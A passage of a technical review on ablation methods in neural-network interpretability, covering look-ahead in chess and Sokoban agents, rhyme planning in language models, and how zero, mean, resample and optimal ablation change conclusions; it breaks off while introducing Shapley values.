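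The failure does not seem to come from the training objective. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. If these positions had appeared in training, Leela would have learned to play that move.

Leela solves none of the forgotten puzzles, so the solve rate would not reflect the loss from cutting the L12H12 entry. An experimenter who recorded only the solve rate would miss working look-ahead.

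An ablation can also raise the solve rate by removing something that masks look-ahead. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention heads, and only the feed-forward part that follows overturns it. Removing that part would restore these solutions. Yet the last layer as a whole improves play. In a tournament between versions of Leela cut off at different layers, the full network rated about 600 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, than the version that stops one layer earlier. The same ablation can therefore improve or worsen performance, depending on the positions tested.

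### One entry or a whole head

Cutting one attention entry is more informative than removing a whole head when the head does more than one thing. Removing L12H12 would cause similar-looking drops in Leela's performance on accepted sacrifices, where the link from the third move's square matters most, and on other puzzles, where the remaining entries matter more. Cruz found that patching all of L11H10 or L11H13 lowers the log odds on some types of puzzle, but cutting their entries between the landing squares has very little effect. These heads contribute something, but apparently not by passing information about future moves back to the present one.

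Whole-head ablation can also identify heads with no obvious connection to foresight. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer (2026)* cites work by Litman on a head that suppresses aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a smaller chess transformer. Removing that head might make the network play worse, but a rule against aimless moves doesn't require looking ahead.

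Even cutting a single entry may be too coarse, because an entry passes on everything that its head reads from a square. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the attention and feed-forward parts of a newer Leela network with many simpler units, only a few of which are active on any square, so that they could remove one unit at a time. In a position where White can give checkmate in one move, Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced part of the lower probability of the mating move to units that gave too much weight to defence. Their method can separate information about attack from information about defence, which cutting an entry cannot do, but their explanation of Leela's choice rests on a detailed study of one position.

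To make a precise cut, the experimenter has to know which link to remove. In the chess studies, experimenters need the puzzle's third move to tell which of 4,096 entries to set to zero. An ordinary position with several reasonable plans has no such guide. The network can also compensate for a narrow cut more easily. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the matching entry in L13H3 as well, the winning move lost its top place in 44.4% of cases instead of 29.9%.

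## Suppressing planned words in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Like Leela's policy network, it is usually a transformer, but it runs a full pass for each token and adds that token to the text before the next pass. It has no recurrent planner to ablate and no board, so an experimenter can't look for a future word on a particular square. But it keeps its activations on every earlier token, and its attention heads can read them when it writes later ones.

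Researchers test whether a language model represents a word near the end of a phrase before writing the phrase, and whether this representation influences the words that lead up to it. Most researchers use rhyming couplets, because the rhyme fixes where the rhyming word will come and roughly how it must sound. If the model plans this way, erasing the representation at the start of a line should change the line well before its last word.

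### Features and suppression

A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that an auxiliary network has learned, and ideally it corresponds to one concept. One such auxiliary network is a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward part of the model with many mostly inactive units, much as Lin and colleagues did for Leela. If h is the input to that part, then

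z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and the imitated output is W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z_i is the activation of feature i, f is a simple nonlinear function, and column i of W_dec is the feature's direction. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which tokens it makes more likely.

To suppress a feature, an experimenter changes z to z′ and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the output of the real feed-forward part. Setting z_i to zero removes the feature. Many experiments instead set z_i to a negative multiple of its usual value, which pushes the model away from the concept and can create activations unlike any in training. In injection, the experimenter switches on a feature that was inactive.

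### The carrot couplet

The best-known experiment is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a set of 30 million features. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced "rabbit" back to features that were active on the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

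When the researchers suppressed the planned words or the rhyme sound at the line break, or injected others, the probabilities for the last word changed accordingly. They also repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It affected the last word only when applied at the line break, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

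Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the ending. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and these helped produce the word "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model used wording that suited the other candidate, writing that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That count may include close synonyms, since one of the listed successes ends in "hare". It also covers only the ending, and the examples vary in how well the rest of the line prepares for it. Injecting "rabbit" after a first line about moonlight produced a line about the path of a lone white rabbit, but injecting "green" after a first line about a bot named Claude produced "who tried to be helpful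 and green", where nothing leads up to the last word.

Injection shows what the model does with a word supplied from outside, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model picks one itself. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features missed some planned words or the model does not always plan.

### The last word and the words before it

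A change in the last word is weak evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also needs information about the rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. That information has to come from the first line through some activation, and suppressing that activation will spoil or change the rhyme whether or not the model used it to choose the words in between.

The words before the end of the line do not have to rhyme. If suppressing "rabbit" changes "like", a representation of a later word has affected the choice of an earlier one. This is look-ahead in the same sense as in Sokoban and chess.

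Even a change in wording can mislead, because a strong enough disturbance will change the wording of almost any line. If the model planned the new ending, the new words should also make that ending more likely than the old words did. An experimenter can check this by deleting the last word and letting the model fill it in again.

### Causal criteria and smaller models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for treating a single feature as evidence of planning. The feature must raise the probability of a token that the model writes later. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They label a case "can't say"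 if the later token already occurs in the prompt or if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

Given the carrot prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes as well as Haiku's line, but no features met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last token. A correct rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model planned it.

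They then studied 60 short programming tasks that the model solves. The model planned on some and improvised on others, sometimes switching from one token to the next. In one task, the program has to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature active on the word "sorted" made a later "1" more likely. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket immediately instead of writing a comma and a sorting rule, and the program failed its test. The comma comes before the "1" and is useful only because of what follows it.

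The criteria can also pick out features that are unlikely to hold a plan. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the prompt. A language model's activations on a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so if the name of the task comes after "find", the activation there cannot contain a choice of formula. Suppressing it must then have changed the program in some other way.

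Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning, which requires the earlier words to prepare for the planned one. They first tested for planning over a very short distance, in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

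To test whether a model plans a noun before choosing "a" or "an", researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero on examples the model got right and multiplied them by five on examples it got wrong. Where the correct answer was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and boosting them raised it. Neither had much effect where the answer was "a". This makes sense if the model uses "a" by default and needs to know the noun only to choose "an". As a control, the researchers did the same to randomly chosen features. Boosting these did not help, though zeroing them sometimes hurt performance.

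The direction for "accountant" might happen to resemble the direction for "an" and so raise the probability of "an". To test this, the researchers froze all other features, so the planned noun could only influence the output directly. This made the effects much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, probably those that promote the articles.

### Conflicting results on couplets

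To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme by setting them to −3 times their normal values, and boosted those for another rhyme sevenfold. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The wording of the second line also changed.

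The new wording did not prepare for the new rhyme, however, so counting changed words alone would have wrongly suggested planning. The researchers removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the model complete each while still under steering. It produced the new rhyme equally often after both. When they stopped steering, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They concluded that these models represent the rhyme in advance but seldom shape a whole line around it.

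Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen-3 family. They averaged a model's activations on first lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. This method uses no learned features. In one example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally completes a line that starts "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

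To test the earlier words of the second line, Maar and colleagues removed its last word and the whole first line, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

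The two tests use different baselines. Maar and colleagues compare a line with chance, so a line can pass because its topic or its last few words favour a rhyme. For example, a second line that mentions the moon makes "night" likely even if the model wrote the line without looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen control for more by comparing two lines for the same couplet, but they keep steering while the model fills in the last word, and the steering may be strong enough to hide the effect of the line's wording.

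Both results would make sense if the models prepare only the last few words of a line. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme to later tokens and recover 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads usually matter only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in their larger models that promote a specific word a little early, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night". When they steered with such features on 100 children's story openings, larger models more often adapted the preceding phrase to fit the word. But the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

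### Whether the line break matters elsewhere

In Haiku, the planned words were represented at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models. Linear probes could predict the rhyme from the line break, and in each family this signal was strongest in the largest model. They then replaced activations with those from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line followed the new rhyme. The table gives results for some of the larger models, with activations replaced in all layers at one token.

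| Model | Parameters (billions) | New rhyme after replacing the rhyme word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 (from Meta) | 70 | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model uses the rhyme information at its line break. The others rely on the rhyme word itself, although a probe can read the rhyme from their line breaks too. Two other sources rely on decoding alone, which doesn't show that a model uses the decoded information. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports probe results in which planning increases with model size within each of four model families, up to 72 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into readable text, and the tool's output mentions possible rhymes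 before Claude completes a couplet.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer in the large Gemma model to five attention heads. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases. Testing the heads only one at a time would therefore have missed their combined effect.

Their experiment is a limited test of planning because it uses only five pairs of prompts and scores the rhyme but not the words before it. Ma and Rui also say that the information on the line break may affect the model only when an experimenter inserts it. Suppressing that information in an ordinary run would help to settle this, although the model could compensate by reading the rhyme word directly.

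*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how the choice of intervention position can mislead. Jacopin suppressed one rhyme and injected another at each token of a four-line prompt, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The probability of the injected word stayed near zero until the last token of the prompt, where it jumped to 46% in one Gemma example. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position is the final token of the prompt, and the line break has no causal effect in these models. In the Gemma example, the prompt stops just before the rhyme word, so the intervention cannot distinguish a plan from a rhyme chosen at the last moment.

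### Preparation or planning

A model can also hold information that is useful for later tokens without planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways this information could arise. In pre-caching, the model computes something on the present token because later tokens will need it. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to help later. The paper tests for pre-caching with "myopic" training, in which errors on later tokens do not adjust the computation on earlier ones. It finds little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and more in larger models.

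*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, because a linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the present token. The task may also matter. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, before writing, models trained on an artificial grammar encode mostly the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also encode much about later tokens.

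Breadcrumbs could explain why a probe finds a rhyme on the line break, but not easily why suppressing "rabbit" changes "like". Pre-caching explains the second result better, but it doesn't amount to planning. The sound of "grab it" may activate "rabbit" and "habit", the mention of a carrot may strengthen "rabbit", and the stronger candidate may then make phrases that usually precede it more likely. Such a model looks ahead to one word without working out what line each candidate would require. Finding two candidates does not settle whether the model plans, because association alone could activate both.

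To separate the two, an experimenter could use couplets in which the most obvious rhyme is a bad choice only because no suitable line leads to it. For instance, a prompt could restrict the middle of the line but not its ending. The experimenter would then keep the candidate words active on the line break but block their influence on features for the phrases that would precede them. This would parallel the chess experiment in which Jenner and colleagues kept a future move but blocked information about its consequences.

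If the model weighs alternatives, the cut should make it return to the obvious rhyme in these couplets and leave its choice unchanged in couplets where that rhyme works. If it only prepares a word, the cut should make the lead-up worse without changing which candidate is strongest. Hanna and Ameisen, like Lindsey and colleagues, suppressed the candidates themselves. That test cannot distinguish the two accounts, because the next-strongest candidate would take over under either one.

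## What to put in place of the removed activation

Removing an activation from a trained network means replacing it with another value, because the later layers still need an input. The ablations described so far used different replacements. Jenner and colleagues set attention entries in a chess network to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues filled the path channels of a Sokoban network with values from a one-step run. Hanna and Ameisen set features in language models to −3 times their usual values. Each replacement deletes different information and disturbs the later layers to a different degree, so a part can seem essential with one replacement and unimportant with another.

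### Four common replacements

Let A be the part under test, A(x) its activation on input x, and M_A(x, a) the network's output on x when the experimenter sets that activation to a. In the table, X′ is an input drawn at random from a reference set, such as a collection of Sokoban positions, and E is the average over that set.

| Method | Output of the ablated network | What it deletes | What it keeps |
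|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M_A(x, 0) | everything the part contributes | nothing |
| Mean | M_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | whatever varies between inputs | the part's average output |
| Resample | M_A(x, A(X′)) | the link between the activation and the current input | the part's usual range of values, with information about some other input |
| Optimal | M_A(x, a*) | whatever varies between inputs | the constant that harms performance least |

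Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average and runs the network once. Resampling runs the network with many different replacements and averages the effects. The two methods give the same answer if the output changes in proportion to the activation, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They choose

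a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact network's output and L measures how far the ablated output is from it. No formula gives a* directly, so they usually start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed.

None of the four replacements depends on the current input. Li and Janson call such methods total ablations, and call a method partial if its replacement depends on the input. The cache ablation in Sokoban and the patching from altered boards in chess are partial. They deliberately keep some information about the board to answer a narrower question.

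### A worked example

Suppose a part of the network outputs 10 when look-ahead favours a certain move and 8 when it does not. A later part subtracts 9 from this output and adds the result to the move's log odds, so the look-ahead signal is +1 or −1. If both cases are equally common, the first part's mean output is 9. Replacing its output with 9 makes the signal 0 on every board, which removes the result of the look-ahead and changes nothing else. Replacing it with 0 makes the signal −9, which lowers the move's log odds nine times as much as any signal did in training.

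Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They take an input x and a partner x′ that differs in the property of interest. If m is the midpoint of the part's two activations and Δ = A(x′) − A(x), then replacing the activation with a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose λ is +1 if the part keeps its real activation, −1 if it gets its partner's, and 0 at the midpoint, so its natural range is from −1 to 1. For a board where the real activation is 10 and the partner's is 8, the midpoint is m = 9 and the difference is Δ = 8 − 10 = −2. Replacing the activation with the mean gives λ = 0, while replacing it with zero gives λ = 2 × 9/(−2) = −9, which is outside the natural range.

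| Replacement | Value | λ when the real output is 10 | λ when the real output is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the real output | +1 | +1 |
| Mean or optimal | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | 10 or 8 at random | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | +9 |

Replacing the activation with zero gives opposite doses on the two boards because Δ changes sign when the boards swap roles. It pushes the network away from the move on both boards, which is the wrong direction on the first and the right direction on the second. Suppose the move's log odds would be 0 without the signal. The intact network then has a 73% chance of making the right decision on either board, and mean ablation reduces this to 50%. Zero ablation reduces it to about 0.01% on the first board but raises it to 99.99% on the second. An experimenter who tested only boards of the second kind would conclude that the network plays better without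 the part.

The usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right decision, rises by 0.38 under mean ablation and by 0.50 under resampling. Under zero ablation, it rises by an average of 4.2 over the two boards. All three methods delete the same signal, so the differences come entirely from what they put in its place.

The mean is neutral here only because the two cases are equally common. If look-ahead favoured the move on 80% of the boards in the reference set, the mean would be 9.6. On those boards λ would be +0.6, so 60% of the signal would remain after the ablation. Chess puzzles pose this risk because the filtered set contains far more sacrifices than ordinary play. If a head's output is high whenever a sacrifice works, replacing it with its mean over the puzzles would keep most of the signal that a mean over ordinary positions would remove.

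Ahmad and colleagues measured real doses in four language models that judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact, and in each model one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Mean ablation of these neurons gave an average dose near 0, but doses on individual pairs were as far as 5.1 from 0, because the formula divides by Δ, which is small when a pair's activations are similar. Resampling from a balanced set should give a dose of +1 or −1 at random, with a variance of 1, but the measured variance was between 1.35 and 2.48.

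Within the natural range, the contributions of later parts of the network changed roughly linearly with the dose, but the response levelled off beyond −1. The −9 in the example therefore measures how far the value lies outside the normal range, not how much damage it does.

The dose axis also helps compare the experiments in earlier sections. Suppose a language model's feature has activation a when the model has planned a word and 0 when it has not. Then m = a/2 and Δ = −a, so setting the feature to zero gives a dose of −1, which is within the natural range. Setting it to −3a, as Hanna and Ameisen did, gives a dose of −7. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for a feature that is usually inactive, although it is extreme for a part that outputs 8 or 10.

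Activation patching from a partner input also gives a dose of −1, which moves the signal twice as far from its real value as a dose of 0 does. If the log odds changed linearly with dose, patching would lower them by twice as much as mean ablation. The loss Jenner and colleagues measured when they patched a chess square is therefore not directly comparable with a loss from mean ablation.

### Deletion and spoofing

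Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input that later parts need. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. To learn what a part contributes, an experimenter wants to measure only the effect of deletion.

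No total ablation does less harm than optimal ablation, measured by the average of L over the same inputs. A total ablation replaces the activation with a value chosen independently of the current input, perhaps at random. Its average harm is an average of the harms done by each possible value, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Optimal ablation uses the value that does the least harm. Since every total ablation deletes all of the part's information about the input, any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, where the replacement value gives later parts misleading information. Optimal ablation can still involve some spoofing, because there may be no value that later parts treat as neutral.

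Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much harm as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling, and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the harm measured with the other three methods was therefore due to spoofing.

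The methods also give different rankings of which parts of a network matter most. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. This partial ablation changes little except the relevant information. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A researcher who used zero ablation to find the most important heads could pick different heads than one who used another method.

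### How much the method changes conclusions

Researchers often test a circuit, a small set of parts that supposedly performs a task, by ablating everything outside it. In Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the test case is the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the same name-completion task. Those researchers had reported that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes in method:

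- Resampling instead of mean ablation gave lower scores, clearly so when they ablated whole parts.
- Ablating at every word, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered the score.
- Ablating the connections between parts, instead of whole parts, raised it. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.
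- Under mean ablation, the score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences.

Some tiny transformers get their weights from a compiled program instead of training, so their correct circuit is known. One of them computes the proportion of characters that are "x" up to each position in a string. One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy and has no effect. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

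In earlier work, three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. All three were based on resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered it perfectly.

The choice of replacement matters for pruning, where researchers permanently remove parts to make a model smaller. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 Small to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could cut the model's size by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they cut it by 33%, leaving only two attention heads, and kept 100% accuracy.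 They suggest that zero ablation pushes later parts outside their normal range, which makes more of the removed parts look necessary.

An extreme result from a single method is therefore hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) set a small group of attention heads to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They had selected these heads for their role in answering trivia questions, yet the model's scores on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of science questions all fell to zero. In a similar 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised two of the four scores and slightly lowered the other two. The smaller model might need information from those heads, or only their usual constant output. Repeating the test with mean ablation would help to distinguish these explanations.

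Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main experiments with zero ablation on five language models and six tasks, then repeated them with mean ablation. They removed each task's circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. The drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons. The conclusions held under both methods, but some individual figures changed. Li and Subramani score necessity as the extra accuracy lost compared with removing random parts, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. In two Llama models, the necessity of one kind of neuron circuit fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

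These results are compatible with Li and Janson's, because two methods can reduce performance by different amounts and still produce the same pattern of drops across tasks.

### Blurred plans and empty plans

Average activations are a particular problem in a network that stores a plan on a grid. Suppose a path channel in the Sokoban network is 1 on each square from which a box will move right and 0 elsewhere. If a typical position has two such squares, averaging over many levels gives about 2/64, or 0.03, on each of the 64 squares inside the outer walls. Averaging the channels for the other directions as well gives a board on which every square, including those that hold walls in the current level, is faintly marked for a push in every direction.

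In mean ablation, each substituted value lies within the channel's normal range, but the pattern as a whole never occurs in a real level. The network's kernels extend routes from active squares, so they might turn the weak averaged activations into false routes, or those activations might be too weak to have any effect. If the solve rate falls, mean ablation alone cannot show whether the cause was the loss of the plan or the averaged pattern that replaced it.

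In a path channel, zero can mean "no plan". The DRC begins every level with a hidden state of zeros, so its later layers received empty path channels throughout training. But negative activations mark routes that have hit a wall, so setting them to zero would erase the evidence that a route had failed, and the network might plan the same route again. And if the experimenter zeroes only some of the channels, the rest of the state still reflects a plan in progress, a combination that does not occur at the start of a level.

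Resampling would insert a clear plan for another level, with routes that may run through walls in the current one. The network often acts on plans that experimenters write into its state, so a drop in solve rate might reflect the harm of following a wrong plan more than the harm of having no plan.

Optimal ablation would replace the activation with the constants that come closest to acting as "no information" for the rest of the network. An experimenter could find them by recording positions from ordinary play and adjusting the constants until the ablated network's move probabilities matched the intact network's as closely as possible. They would have to choose between fitting one constant per channel and one per square. Constants fitted per square could encode regularities of the levels, such as the outer walls.

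The positions used to fit the constant also matter. With Sandmann and colleagues' fixed push away from safe play, Leela also solved puzzles that no layer had solved, so a constant can improve results on puzzles without carrying any information about the board. If optimal ablation is fitted on puzzles, it might produce such a constant and make the removed look-ahead seem less important than it was. Fitting the constant on ordinary positions and testing it on puzzles would reduce this risk.

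Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC solves no levels when they replace its whole hidden state with the average. This result would be more informative if they also tried resetting the state to zeros at the same moments, which would delete exactly the same information. If the network then solved some levels, spoofing by the average state must have caused part of the first result.

Attention entries in the chess network are a simpler case. The 64 entries that determine what one square takes in add up to 1, so their average is about 0.016 and zero is a nearly normal value for most of them. Zero is less normal for an entry that holds most of the weight, because removing it makes the head's output unusually small. Sandmann and colleagues added a control that tests for this by cutting the largest of the other entries.

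Their count of forgotten puzzles could depend more heavily on the method, because they read each layer's favoured move by zeroing all later layers. Li and Janson describe the equivalent reading of a language model as zero ablation of its later layers. They propose instead replacing only the later attention layers' outputs with optimal constants and keeping the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions read this way nearly matched the model's final output from around layer 35. A widely used method that trains a linear map for each layer did not match it as closely even at the last layer. A similar reading of Leela might find solutions to other puzzles in its middle layers, or fail to find some that zero ablation seemed to reveal.

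### Shifts that grow over time

Replacing an activation in the chess network affects only one forward pass. Later layers may receive unfamiliar activations (activation shift), but the network processes the next position from scratch. A recurrent network carries the disturbance forward because each tick takes the previous tick's state as input. In a 30-move Sokoban level, a DRC with three ticks per move runs for 90 ticks, and an unfamiliar value at the start can affect all of them.

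How often the experimenter replaces the activation matters as much as the replacement value. If they overwrite a path channel once per move, the network can partly rebuild its route within the same move. If they overwrite it at every tick, later layers never receive a route from that channel. They also need to overwrite both the layer's output h and its cell state c, because if they replace only h, the network can restore the route from c at the next tick.

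A game-playing agent is also subject to state shift, where "state" means the board position, not the hidden state. When an ablated network makes a mistake, it reaches a position unlike those in its recent training and plays worse because the position is unfamiliar. These extra mistakes do not show that the removed part was important in those later positions.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the ablation gives a network a 2% chance of a harmless mistake on each of 30 moves, and that after the first mistake every later move has a 10% chance of losing the level. The network solves 0.98^30, or about 55%, of levels without a mistake and about 13% after making one, for a total of about 67%. It loses a third of the levels even though it chooses the right move 98% of the time in familiar positions.

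An experimenter can avoid state shift by measuring single decisions on fixed states. They record the boards and hidden states of the intact network, apply the ablation for one move, and measure the change in log odds. The chess studies work this way because each puzzle is a fixed position. The Sokoban cache ablation instead reports the solve rate over whole levels. Two tests fall between these approaches.

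| Test | When the experimenter replaces the activation | Whose moves the level follows | Shifts that can affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | at one move | the intact network's | activation shift within that move |
| Replay | at every move | the intact network's | activation shift that builds up in the hidden state |
| One removal, then normal play | at one move | the network's own | the after-effects of one removal, on the board and in the hidden state |
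| Whole level | at every move | the ablated network's | all of the above, repeated at every move |

Tests of single decisions have weaknesses too. If two routes are equally good, the ablated network may switch from one to the other, which lowers the log odds of the recorded move without making play worse. A test that removes the activation once and doesn't play on may also miss the loss of a part of the plan that would have mattered 20 moves later, because the next few moves are already settled.

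Comparing the tests can show where a loss comes from. If an ablation barely changes single decisions but sharply lowers performance on whole levels, the damage accumulates over many steps. The replay test would then show whether it accumulates in the hidden state. If single decisions already get worse, the experimenter can check which ones, for instance whether they are the pushes that matter for a later box.

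### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation is still the right way to test whether a network can do without a part altogether, because other replacement values remove too little. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the part. Mean ablation is the same as replacing the part with a constant.

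Mean ablation and resampling also keep anything that is the same across the reference set, which can include part of the ability under test. Miller and colleagues give the example of name completion, where part of the task is to work out that the next word should be a name. This is true of every sentence in the set, so mean ablation preserves that information and zero ablation does not. Similarly, if every position in a chess test set ended in a rook checkmate, a head that signalled "a rook mate is available" would have nearly the same output throughout, and mean ablation would make it look unimportant.

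Look-ahead normally depends on the position, so mean ablation or resampling should delete its results if the reference set is varied. Zero ablation needs no reference set, which makes it easier to reproduce, and zero is a natural value for features, attention entries and path channels that are usually inactive. The main weakness of zero ablation is that a large drop may reflect only the loss of a constant that later parts of the network depend on, like the 9 in the worked example.

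### When agreement settles the matter

Li and Janson's proof implies that a small drop is stronger evidence than a large one. If any total ablation does little harm on a set of positions, optimal ablation does no more harm on the same set. A single small drop, even under crude zero ablation, therefore shows that the network can manage on those positions without the part's information, though another part may be supplying the same information. The guarantee covers the average loss that optimal ablation minimises, but not the solve rate.

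A large drop needs more support, because spoofing could have caused it. If the drop persists under optimal ablation, further methods would add little, because every other total ablation must do at least as much harm. Without optimal ablation, agreement between zero, mean and resampling ablation is useful because they go wrong in different ways. For a path channel, they would insert an empty plan, a blurred plan and a wrong plan, respectively. If all three lower the log odds of good moves by similar amounts on fixed states, a side effect of one particular value is unlikely to explain the loss. Agreement between two methods that would fail for the same reason, such as two averages over the same levels, is much weaker evidence.

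The methods don't need to agree on the size of a loss if they agree on the relevant comparison. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the contrast between kinds of circuit held even though the figures changed with the method. The equivalent result in Sokoban would be that path channels matter more than non-path channels under every replacement.

Differences between the replacements can also be informative. If replacing a part's activation with zero hurts performance much more than replacing it with the mean, the network probably depends on the part's constant output, which is not evidence of look-ahead. If resampling hurts much more than the optimal constant, the network may be acting on the plan inserted from another input. In that case, it does use the part to choose its moves, but the drop in performance overstates how much it loses when the part holds no plan.

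## Redundant parts and compensation

Removing a part may barely change performance even if that part was doing look-ahead, because other parts may hold the same information or make up for the loss. An experimenter who removes a chess network's attention heads one at a time and finds no effect could therefore conclude that the network does not look ahead, even though several of its heads carry information about future moves.

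### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose that heads A and B both bring information about the third move to the square where the first move lands, and that the network needs only one of them. With either head removed, the network still solves every position in a test set, so single ablation gives each head an importance of zero. Removing both lowers accuracy from 100% to 0%. This joint ablation shows that the pair matters, but not how much of the drop to attribute to each head.

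The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides the joint loss between the heads. It averages what a head adds over every order in which an experimenter could put the heads back. If v(S) is the solve rate when only the heads in the set S are present, then for two heads

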